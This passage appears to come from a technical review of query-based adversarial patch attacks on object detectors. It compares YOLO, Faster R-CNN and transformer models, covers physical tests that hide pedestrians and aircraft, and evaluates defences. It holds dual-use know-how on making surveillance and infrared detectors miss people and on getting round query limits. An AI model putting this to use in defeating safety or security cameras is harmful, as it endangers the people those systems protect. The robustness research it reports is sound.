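An attacker who plans several attacks on one image can also save queries by finding out only once where the detector is sensitive. Navaratnarajah and colleagues do this in BlackCAtt, which adds faint noise to the pixels that a detection depends on rather than applying a patch. A tool called ReX finds these pixels by covering parts of the image and checking whether the detection survives. It ranks the pixels by importance and uses the ranking to choose the decisive set. This takes about 2,125 calls to the detector, and later attacks on the same image can reuse the set.

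Finding these pixels takes more queries than it saves in later attacks. When the researchers restricted Sparse-RS to them on YOLOv11, the average number of queries fell from 432 to 268 for removing a detection and from 930 to 641 for changing its label, but rose from 104 to 173 for adding one. Running all three attacks on one image would therefore save about 380 queries, far fewer than the 2,125 used to find the pixels. The success rate for removal also fell, from 76.9 to 64.1 percent. This may explain some of the apparent saving, because the average includes only successful attacks and falls when difficult images drop out.

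Restricting the search makes the attacker's change less visible. With Square Attack, it reduced the share of altered values in the image from 98.7 percent to 7.2 percent. This matters little for a patch, which is visible anyway.

The decisive pixels might help in choosing where to put a patch. In about 62 percent of YOLO's detections, some of them lay outside the object's box. Disturbing the pixels inside the box once removed the detection in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for those outside, so the object is the better place to start. But locating the pixels takes about twice as many queries as PatchBandit's complete search on YOLOv5, which has a median of 1,079. Locating them makes more sense when one map can be reused for many objects, as with ColorFD's map for a class of aircraft.

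### A fair comparison

None of the attacks above runs the same search on a matched classifier and detector. ResNet-50 would suit such a test because it is a common classifier and the backbone of many Faster R-CNN models. A researcher would choose photographs with one object, paste a patch of the same size in the same place, and run the same random search on both models until the correct class's score falls below a fixed value. Returning the detector's raw boxes and low scores at first would give the detector attack nearly the same information as the classifier attack.

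The next runs would add one complication at a time: NMS, then a threshold of 0.3, then a second object. Testing NMS and the threshold matters most, because the effects of replacement boxes and hidden scores are so far supported only by argument, while those of extra objects and averaging have at least rough measurements. At 2,000 calls for each of 100 photographs, one condition would take 200,000 image calls, fewer than a single BBNP run that tests each candidate on two images.

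## Do YOLO, two-stage and transformer detectors differ?

Success criteria and image sets vary too much across papers to compare a YOLO result from one with a transformer result from another. Several papers test the same attack on more than one kind of detector. The transformer was the hardest to attack in the four patch studies below that include one. Faster R-CNN was sometimes harder to attack than YOLO and sometimes easier.

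### YOLO and Faster R-CNN

| Attack | What counts as a success | YOLO | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporate Attack | every object in the image hidden | 84% (YOLOv3) | 48% |
| Cross-modal patch | pedestrian hidden from both cameras | 73.3% (YOLOv3) | 69.2% |
| PatchBandit | top class's score falls to 0.10 or less | 77.5% (YOLOv5) | 89.7% |
| ColorFD, unguided | aircraft hidden | 70.8% (YOLOv5u) | 95.1% |

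For the cross-modal patch, the difference is only five of 120 images, which could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues report that AP fell less with Faster R-CNN than with YOLOv3 on visible images (89 percent versus 99 percent) but more on infrared images (84 percent versus 74 percent).

PatchBandit's advantage on Faster R-CNN is more convincing because the median patch it needed covered only 0.92 percent of the image, compared with 8.32 percent on YOLOv5. Faster R-CNN was also easier to attack when MohajerAnsari and colleagues fixed the patch size. An 80-pixel patch succeeded on 66.2 percent of images with Faster R-CNN and 48.2 percent with YOLOv5. With a 160-pixel patch, the rates were 79.6 and 71.1 percent.

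In the aircraft tests by Guo and colleagues, every method, including the two gradient-based attacks, hid more aircraft from Faster R-CNN than from either YOLO detector. Even unoptimised noise patches hid 46 of the 407 aircraft from Faster R-CNN, compared with 12 from YOLOv5u. The difference may be due more to training than to the number of stages. Guo and colleagues trained the YOLO detectors with the Ultralytics software and Faster R-CNN with MMDetection. By default, Ultralytics trains on heavily altered images, including collages of several photographs, while MMDetection's standard recipe for Faster R-CNN mostly resizes and flips the training images.

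Gradient-based attacks don't settle the question either. The BigGAN patches described earlier were least effective on Faster R-CNN. But in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), an attack that suppresses both the region proposals and the final detections lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 1.0 to 0.21. The same kind of attack lowered the AP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, to 0.30, so having a proposal network to attack can't be the main reason for the drop. AP fell only modestly on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, although the ASR was high on all the detectors. A ranking by AP would make the YOLO models look much more robust than a ranking by ASR would.

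### Why did probing hurt ColorFD on Faster R-CNN?

Probing each aircraft for sensitive regions helped ColorFD on both YOLO detectors, but on Faster R-CNN it lowered the attack success rate from 95.09 to 88.21 percent, or from 387 aircraft to 359.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the hidden region proposals are the cause. A square might weaken many of the proposals on an aircraft without changing the final score much, as long as one good proposal reaches the second stage, so the probe would overlook a useful spot. This explanation is untested, although the paper calls it likely in the results and the primary cause in the limitations.

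It also has to fit the success of the unguided search, which uses the same final scores and still hides 95 percent of the aircraft. Those scores are clearly good enough to guide a search that moves four squares at once, but they could be a poor guide to the effect of a single square. For example, Faster R-CNN's score might stay close to 1 until several parts of the aircraft are covered, which could happen with or without hidden proposals.

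On Faster R-CNN, noise inside the probed regions hid only 22 aircraft, compared with 46 for noise that wasn't confined to them. The detector misses 16 without any patch. If probing had simply failed to find anything useful, the two noise results should be about the same, so the gap suggests a different problem. One possible reason is that the probed regions are small, so the four squares may overlap or sit close together and leave most of the aircraft visible.

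ColorFD's shared map for jets gives the squares more room, and it helped on Faster R-CNN:

| Jets hidden from Faster R-CNN (of 306) | Noise patches | ColorFD |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the aircraft | 42 | 298 |
| In the individually probed regions | 20 | 269 |
| Guided by the shared map | 59 | 304 |

The map is built from the individual probes, so they must contain some useful information about where Faster R-CNN is sensitive. Averaging over 306 jets may cancel the errors in single probes, which would fit the view that final scores are a noisy guide. Averaging also produces wider regions, and ColorFD lets the fourth square go anywhere, which would fit the crowding explanation.

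Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would restrict the search to random regions the same size as the probed ones, to measure the effect of crowding alone. The second would record the proposal network's scores during probing and check whether regions chosen from those scores work better. Guo and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on their own hardware, so they could read these scores in a test, although a real attacker couldn't.

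### Are transformers harder to attack?

PatchBandit succeeded on 59.1 percent of images against YOLOS, a transformer detector, compared with 77.5 percent against YOLOv5. With fixed patches of 80 and 160 pixels, its success rates against YOLOS were 36.0 and 55.4 percent, again lower than against the other two detectors.

YOLOS probably also took many more queries than YOLOv5. PatchBandit usually makes one image call plus 22 per round. None of the medians reported for YOLOS (such as 290 for the full method and 35 for 160-pixel patches) fits that pattern, so they more likely count rounds. If so, 290 rounds would be about 6,400 image calls, six times as many as on YOLOv5.

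Lapid and colleagues tested BBNP on three YOLO models, SSD-L (a light one-stage detector) and L-DETR (a light transformer). The table gives the AP for people in percent, with the best of the runs for BBNP and for NES on pixels:

| Detector | No patch | NES on pixels | BBNP | GAN patch with gradients | Pixel patch with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 23.2 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
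| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 77.9 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 71.8 | 28.6 | 36.1 | 25.6 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 67.2 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 43.7 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 87.7 | 57.3 | 86.6 | 85.9 |

L-DETR, the transformer, keeps the highest AP under every attack. However, SSD-L starts from a much lower AP, and BBNP lowers it by slightly less (35 points) than it lowers L-DETR's (38). The pixel NES patches seem to do little more than cover part of the person. BBNP's patches lower AP by 30 points more than the NES patches do on both SSD-L and L-DETR, and by 43 to 62 points more on the YOLO models. By this measure, L-DETR is no more robust to BBNP than SSD-L is.

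L-DETR does seem to cope better than Tiny-YOLOv3 with occlusion itself, since it loses 8 points under the NES patch and Tiny-YOLOv3 loses 22. This agrees with *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023), which found that DETR handles occlusion well. The paper also found that adversarial stickers can still mislead DETR by drawing its attention.

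I would give the two gradient-based patches little weight as evidence that L-DETR is robust. They left AP at about 86, hardly better than a pixel search that had found almost nothing. BBNP reached 57.3 with less information, so the gradient-based attacks missed much stronger patches. Lapid and colleagues kept these attacks' default settings, which were chosen for YOLO detectors. The pixel attack was also designed to lower objectness, which a DETR model doesn't compute as a separate value.

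Even BBNP's results may understate how vulnerable L-DETR is. Lapid and colleagues studied BBNP's settings on Tiny-YOLOv3. Its eight runs on L-DETR gave APs from 57.3 to 77.7, a wider range than the 37.2 to 44.1 on SSD-L. With this much variation, more runs or a longer search could well find a better patch.

Infrared attacks show a similar gap. Hu and Shi's curved strips succeeded on DETR in 33.3 percent of cases, compared with an average of 76.8 percent over the advanced detectors they tested, including DETR. They suggest that transformers may be more robust. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024), which uses lines, triangles and ellipses, also found DETR the hardest to fool. But its ellipses succeeded in 92.5 percent of cases on average over at most six detectors, so they must have succeeded on DETR at least 55 percent of the time, even if they always succeeded on the others. DETR's resistance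 therefore seems to depend a lot on the shape, although the ellipses may also have covered more of the pedestrian.

Attacks that spread a faint disturbance over the image give mixed results:

- *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) used standard gradient-based attacks and found DETR models about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors. It concludes that attention gives no extra protection.
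- *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) computes gradients on several substitute networks and uses queries to adjust the weight of each. With two substitutes, it fooled Deformable DETR on 74 percent of images, compared with 81 and 86 percent for two convolutional detectors. With five, it reached at least 99 percent on all three, using about two queries per image.
- *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024) compared two evolutionary searches that try to keep the disturbance small. The more elaborate one clearly improved on the simpler one on Faster R-CNN, but much less so on DETR.
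- Navaratnarajah and colleagues changed the pixels that a detection depends on, in a single step. Inside the object's box, this removed 7.8 percent of YOLO's detections but only 0.10 percent of those of the transformer RT-DETR. The successful changes on RT-DETR were also much smaller (163 pixels on average instead of 3,001), so the two detectors may not have faced equally large disturbances.

Transformer detectors resist attacks well when the attacker has to estimate a direction from scores or make a single blind change, but poorly when the attacker has good gradients. I think they are still vulnerable, but their weaknesses are harder to find by querying. This protects them against an attacker with a limited number of queries, though a better search method could remove that protection.

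### Using a patch on another detector

Lapid and colleagues also took the best BBNP patch for each detector and tested it on the other four. The table gives the AP in percent, with the results on the original detector in bold:

| Patch found on | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | **23.2** | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | **16.3** | 36.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
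| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | **28.6** | 59.3 | 77.1 |
| SSD-L | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | **37.2** | 76.7 |
| L-DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | **57.3** |

Querying the target itself helps most on Tiny-YOLOv4 and L-DETR, where it lowers AP by about 28 and 19 points more than the best patch made for another detector. On YOLOv5s, the patch made for Tiny-YOLOv3 lowers AP by only 7 points less than the best patch made for YOLOv5s. An attacker with a local copy of Tiny-YOLOv3 could run the whole search on it and send no queries to YOLOv5s.

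Patches transfer better from L-DETR to the YOLO models than in the other direction. L-DETR's patch lowers the AP of the three YOLO models to about 45, while their patches leave L-DETR's AP at 77 or more. Part of this difference arises because covering a person lowers L-DETR's AP less. Lapid and colleagues write that patches from L-DETR had the highest success on Tiny-YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and SSD-L. This is true only if it means that BBNP beat the other attack methods when all of them used L-DETR to make their patches. Among BBNP's own patches, the one from Tiny-YOLOv4 transfers best to Tiny-YOLOv3, and the one from Tiny-YOLOv3 transfers best to YOLOv5s and SSD-L.

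Small differences between rows may not mean much, because the results seem to come from two batches with different test conditions. The patches from plain random search on pixels are close to noise, so it should hardly matter which detector they were made for. Yet YOLOv5s has an AP of 74 to 76 with patches made for a YOLO model and about 85 with patches made for SSD-L or L-DETR. On the two Tiny models, AP is instead 5 to 10 points lower with the SSD-L and L-DETR patches. The asymmetry between L-DETR and the YOLO models is too large to be explained by different test conditions.

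BBNP isn't always the best method for transfer either. Square Attack's patch for YOLOv5s lowers Tiny-YOLOv3 to 32.5, while BBNP's lowers it only to 41.2. Square Attack did worse when it searched on Tiny-YOLOv3 directly (43.9), which suggests that the direct search was far from finding the best patch.

### Newer YOLO versions and detectors without NMS

Most of these patch results come from tests on YOLOv3 to YOLOv5. The ColorFD tests used YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u, which are somewhat more modern than the original versions because Ultralytics rebuilt them with YOLOv8's output layers. Wei and colleagues also tested their cross-modal patch on YOLOv7. Results on older versions may carry over fairly well to newer ones. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacks traffic light detection with patches, found YOLOv7 only slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8 and attributes the difference to YOLOv8's better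 training.

No one seems to have published a test of query-based patches on YOLOv10, YOLO26 or RT-DETR, which all work without NMS. The gradient-based patches in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* lower YOLOv10's accuracy, so removing NMS doesn't make a detector immune to patches. BBNP and PatchBandit have already been tested on detectors without NMS (L-DETR and YOLOS), but both detectors are transformers, so the results can't show whether the lack of NMS made any difference.

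Removing NMS should make the search easier in one respect. In the earlier street example, NMS hid a second box on the pedestrian with a score of 0.84, which replaced the first box as soon as the first box's score fell below that. A detector trained to return one box per object should give the second box a very low score, perhaps 0.05. If a patch lowers the first box's score from 0.91 to 0.40, the attacker sees the whole drop.

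The second box may not stay at 0.05, though. In a DETR model, the possible detections exchange information through attention, which helps the model avoid duplicates. When a patch lowers one detection's score, another's may rise, and the attacker won't see the second detection until its score passes the threshold. Replacement boxes could therefore still appear, and they would be harder to predict than with NMS, where they already exist but are suppressed.

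Attacks that exploit NMS would lose some of their effect on detectors without it. GARSDC adds false boxes partly so that NMS will discard correct ones. Without NMS, a false box can't remove other boxes, but it would still count as an error and could cause problems in later processing. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a similar change for attacks that try to slow a system down. Some of these gave NMS too many boxes to process, which no longer works on detectors without it. A newer attack, TrackFlood, doesn't slow YOLOv10, YOLO26 or RT-DETR themselves, but it slows the software that tracks their detections from frame to frame.

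YOLOv10 would suit a test of how NMS affects a patch search. It is trained with two sets of output layers on the same network, one that needs NMS and one that doesn't. A researcher could keep both after training and run the same search on each, with the same images and score threshold. If the two searches take about the same number of queries, replacement boxes matter little, and the resistance of L-DETR and YOLOS must come from something else.

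## Do the patches survive printing and defences?

Almost all the success rates so far come from patches that a program pasted into image files. Four of the query-based attacks also have physical tests, all of them small:

| Attack | Physical test | Result | Comparison without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBandit | four photographed conditions, three bottles | wrong top label in two | clean scores above 0.90 |
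| ColorFD | four model aircraft, fixed camera | all four missed | same scenes before the attack |
| Cross-modal patch | six conditions, about 200 video frames each | hidden in 46.5 to 73.5% of frames | none in the results |
| UPPA | 232 infrared images at seven distances | hidden in 92.6% of images | none in the results |

BBNP has only digital results, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues point out in their comparison of attacks, although the full title of its paper calls the attack physical.

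### A bottle and four model aircraft

For PatchBandit, MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch made for a bottle and photographed it from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle "chair" (0.59) from the front and "tvmonitor" (0.35) from a 10-degree angle. When they moved the patch to two other bottles, the detector still returned "bottle", with scores of 0.41 and 0.81. They count these two results in the attack's favour because the boxes were misplaced.

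Neither would pass the paper's digital test, which requires a final score of 0.10 or less. The other two photographs might not pass either, since the results give only the top label and the detector may also have returned "bottle" with a lower score. No photograph shows a plain patch of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from covering the bottle.

Guo and colleagues put ColorFD's coloured squares on four model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all four. The colours and positions differed slightly from the digital design, so the attack tolerates some error. But an attack that works half the time would still succeed on all four aircraft in one of every 16 such tests. The camera also stayed in one place, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the attack.

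### Pedestrians in front of real cameras

Wei and colleagues filmed a pedestrian wearing their cross-modal patch for 20 seconds in each condition. To succeed, the patch had to hide the person from both detectors, as in the digital tests.

| Condition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Standing indoors, facing the camera, 4 metres away | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
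| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

The first rate is almost the same as the digital rate of 73.3 percent, but the digital rate was measured on 120 images and the physical rate on the frames of a short video. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate photographs. The detection threshold was 0.7, so a pedestrian with a score of 0.65 counts as hidden, although many systems would still report that person.

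The drop at 30 degrees makes sense for a patch that works through its outline, because a flat shape turned by 30 degrees looks 13 percent narrower, and small errors weakened the attack in the digital tests. Shifting the patch by three pixels lowered the ASR from 73.3 to 64.2 percent, and shifting it by five lowered it to 55.0 percent. With a tenth of the patch missing, the ASR was 60.8 percent.

UPPA, the universal infrared pattern by Hu and colleagues, has the highest physical success rate. It hid the pedestrian from YOLOv3 in every image at distances from 4.8 to 6.0 metres, and in 85.3 percent of images at 8.4 metres. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to the pedestrian's smaller size in the image.

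The paper's percentages at the four longest distances fit 31, 29, 31 and 34 images, but it lists 33, 37, 34 and 37, so it seems to have left out 16 images. The seven rates would then give an overall ASR of 94.9 percent instead of 92.6.

More surprisingly, the physical ASR is higher than any of UPPA's digital rates on YOLOv3, which range from 35.7 to 86.2 percent over five datasets. A physical patch shouldn't normally work better than its digital version. The physical images may show fewer people and poses than the datasets. In the demonstration photographs, the pedestrian also wears the patches inside a raincoat, which might hide some body heat by itself. Photographs of the same person in the raincoat without the patches would show how much the raincoat contributes.

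### No search through a real camera

In all four studies, the researchers ran the search on image files and made a physical version of only the finished design. No one seems to have published a search that tests each candidate detector patch by photographing it with a real camera. Such a search would be slow, since even PatchBandit's median of 177 calls on Faster R-CNN would mean making and photographing about 177 patches. The score also changes from frame to frame for reasons unrelated to the patch, which would make similar candidates hard to compare.

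These attacks therefore need a detector that accepts the attacker's own image files and returns its detections. If a surveillance system takes images only from its own cameras, an attacker would have to search for a patch on another detector and hope that it transfers. In UPPA's digital tests, the pattern found on YOLOv3 hid 60.2 percent of pedestrians from Faster R-CNN, compared with 89.9 percent for a pattern found on Faster R-CNN itself. On DETR, the rates were 14.3 and 20.2 percent.

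### Making the search harder

A defender can interfere with the search or with the finished patch:

| Defence | What it disrupts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return labels without scores | ranking candidates by score | attacks without scores exist, but their detector tests used faint disturbances |
| Round the scores | comparing similar candidates | mainly from classifiers |
| Limit queries | running a long search | indirect, from shorter patch searches on detectors |
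| Detect similar queries | testing many candidates on the same image | mainly from classifiers |
| Train on attacked images | the patch's effect on the detector | two query-based patches, and white-box patches |
| Find or remove patches | the patch's effect, including during the search | mostly white-box patches |

Returning labels without scores hides small improvements from the attacker. This should slow down a per-image attack more than a universal one, because a universal attacker can still roughly measure progress by counting the images in which the patch hides an object. Withholding scores also makes the detector less useful to honest users, who need them to choose their own threshold.

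Rounding scores has a similar but weaker effect. In the earlier NES example, one noise sample gave scores of 0.79 when added and 0.81 when subtracted. Rounded to one decimal place, both scores would be 0.8, and the attacker would learn nothing from that sample. But a large drop in score would still be visible after rounding. PatchBandit's fixed 160-pixel patch often succeeded within a few rounds, probably by covering the object, and rounding would hardly affect that attack.

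Guo and colleagues found that ColorFD succeeded much more often with 100 generations than with 50, but only slightly more often with 150 than with 100. This is some indirect evidence that query limits can help, since stopping the search at 50 generations would have protected some aircraft. PatchBandit would be harder to stop this way because it often needs only a few hundred calls.

A low limit on calls is also impractical for a service that processes video. A camera sending ten images a second makes 36,000 calls an hour, enough for about 33 PatchBandit runs of median length on YOLOv5. BBNP needs at least 110,000 calls, which the same camera would make in about three hours.

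A defender can look for sequences of similar queries instead of counting queries. PatchBandit sends the same photograph hundreds of times with only a small square changed, and a universal search repeatedly reuses the same set of photographs. This is unusual for a service where people upload unrelated pictures. But a fixed surveillance camera also sends thousands of nearly identical images, so the defence could raise many false alarms in that setting. Published evaluations have found weaknesses in query-sequence detectors, so these detectors shouldn't be the only safeguard.

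None of these four measures helps if the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the detector, as the researchers did in the physical tests.

### Defences tested on query-based patches

Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images, has been the most effective defence in the few tests on query-based patches. Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate of their cross-modal patch from 73.3 to 50.0 percent. Smoothing the image lowered it only to 64.2 percent, about the same drop as misplacing the patch by three pixels caused. They explain that smoothing removes little from the patch because its colour is uniform.

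Hu and colleagues tested UPPA on YOLOv3 with the MFNet infrared images. Adversarial training lowered the ASR from 86.2 to 28.2 percent. When they repeated the search against the retrained detector, the ASR rose only to 36.9 percent. A defence designed to restore the covered parts of the image left the ASR at 66.1 percent.

The adversarial training result is encouraging, but the defence results don't include the retrained detector's accuracy on clean images. If retraining made the detector miss more people in clean images, the ASR wouldn't reflect this, because it excludes those people.

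### The unified evaluation of patch defences

Most defences against patches try to find the patch and then cover, blur or replace it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions. It used 13 white-box attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, which were pasted into 94,000 images.

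The table shows the AP for people, in percent, for six of the defences. The lowest AP is the worst result across all detectors and hiding attacks.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | an autoencoder reconstructs parts of ordinary images well but not patches | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | compares regions of the image using a large segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
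| NAPGuard | a detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | a segmentation model trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| DIFFender | uses a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. Accuracy at locating patches is a poor way to judge a defence, because NutNet protected the detectors best but was only average at locating patches, where NAPGuard was the most accurate.

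The defences improved AP least against patches that look like ordinary pictures. NutNet raised AP from 73.5 to 80.5 percent against the BigGAN patches described earlier, and from 36.6 to 68.0 percent against T-SEA, a stronger attack with less natural patches. The protected detector therefore still did better against the BigGAN patches, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as bypassing the defences. At least against NutNet, looking natural doesn't make up for the patches' weaker effect on the detector. This is relevant to BBNP, which also searches BigGAN.

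Defences that learn to recognise patches depend heavily on which patches they are trained on. SAC's AP against the AdvCloak attack rose from 4.2 percent to 71.3 percent after retraining on the new collection, without any AdvCloak patches. Across three defences and seven attacks, retraining raised AP by an average of 15.1 points.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of patch at different distances, angles and light levels, giving 540 frames. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on these frames too. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

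Two of the eleven defences have a mathematical guarantee. One of them, ObjectSeeker, runs the detector several times with different parts of the image masked, so that the patch is hidden in some runs. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found the patch, so it also covers query-based attacks. But it requires limits on the number and size of patches, and ColorFD's four squares per aircraft could easily exceed them. With a single patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised AP from 32.2 to 69.2 percent, while NutNet raised it to 87.4 percent.

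### DisPatch and spectral decomposition

Removing a suspicious region can also remove part of a real object. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the region with generated content. It divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, labelled black and white like a chessboard. A diffusion model redraws the white cells from the surrounding black ones, and the black cells from the white ones. Together, the two passes produce a new version of the whole image.

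DisPatch then measures how much each pixel has changed and sorts the pixels into two groups. It replaces the group that changed more with the new version and keeps the original pixels in the other. A patch should change more than ordinary content, because the model was trained on clean images. The method always creates two groups, so it also replaces parts of clean images. This seems to do little harm, since mAP on clean images rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1 percent.

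Under three white-box hiding attacks on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR, the DisPatch defence raised the mean mAP from 68.6 to 89.3 percent. PAD reached 87.2 percent and NutNet 81.2. ObjectSeeker reached 49.7 percent on the two detectors it could protect, below the 70 percent those detectors reached with no defence. Most of these images contain several patches, which ObjectSeeker's guarantee doesn't cover.

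Ma and colleagues also filmed a person wearing a printed gradient-based patch and tested 600 frames. The patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80 to 100 percent of frames, depending on the setting, and DisPatch reduced this to between 17 and 26 percent. On Faster R-CNN, DisPatch reduced the rate from 36–43 percent to at most 9 percent. The person was counted as hidden whenever the detection score was below 0.9, so these rates are higher than they would be with an ordinary, lower threshold. The test used only one patch design.

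*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASD, a defence that looks for patches by the strength of their detail. A wavelet transform separates the image into layers, from fine edges to broader light and dark areas. In the patches and clothing patterns examined, most of these layers were much stronger than in ordinary image regions. ASD blurs the regions where any layer exceeds a set threshold. It repeats the detection with different numbers of layers, because the same patch has finer detail when it is further away, and merges the results with NMS.

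An attacker can respond with a low-contrast patch. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN protected by ASD fell to 58.8 percent. They therefore combine ASD with an adversarially trained detector, which better resists faint patterns. Under the patch attack by Thys and colleagues, adversarial training alone gave an AP of 55.5 percent, and adding ASD raised it to 88.0 percent. These figures come from attacks adapted to each defence. Over four patch and clothing attacks, the combination averaged 68.7 percent, against 47.0 percent for the next best defence. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

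The physical test is less informative about ASD. Zhang and colleagues used videos of people in adversarial clothing, with 192 frames for each of two designs. The combined defence reached an AP of 100 percent on both designs, but adversarial training alone reached 99 and 100 percent. The clothing was also designed to attack an undefended detector.

### Would these filters stop a query-based attack?

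None of these three evaluations includes a patch found by queries. The results may still carry over, since a filter acts on a patch regardless of how the attacker found it. But an attacker who queries a protected system receives detections made after filtering, so the search favours patches that get past the filter, even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

Zheng and colleagues found that PAD and DIFFender remained relatively effective against attacks designed to defeat them. They attribute this to the complexity of PAD's segmentation model and the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model, which make it hard to optimise a patch with gradients. A query-based search doesn't use gradients, so a complex model may not give the same protection. Randomness could still help, because the same patch would get a different score on each query.

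The adaptive attacks on DisPatch leave a similar gap. Ma and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss that favours patches that change little when the diffusion model redraws them. This made the patches much weaker, and mAP with DisPatch stayed above 90 percent for one attack and above 84 percent for the other. A query-based search would have no such term and would use only the final detections.

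The most useful test would run PatchBandit and BBNP against a detector with NutNet or DisPatch switched on throughout the search. Its results should include the number of queries as well as the success rate, because a filter can also slow the search. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, which would add about six minutes to a PatchBandit run of 1,079 calls and almost ten hours to a BBNP run, even with one image per candidate.
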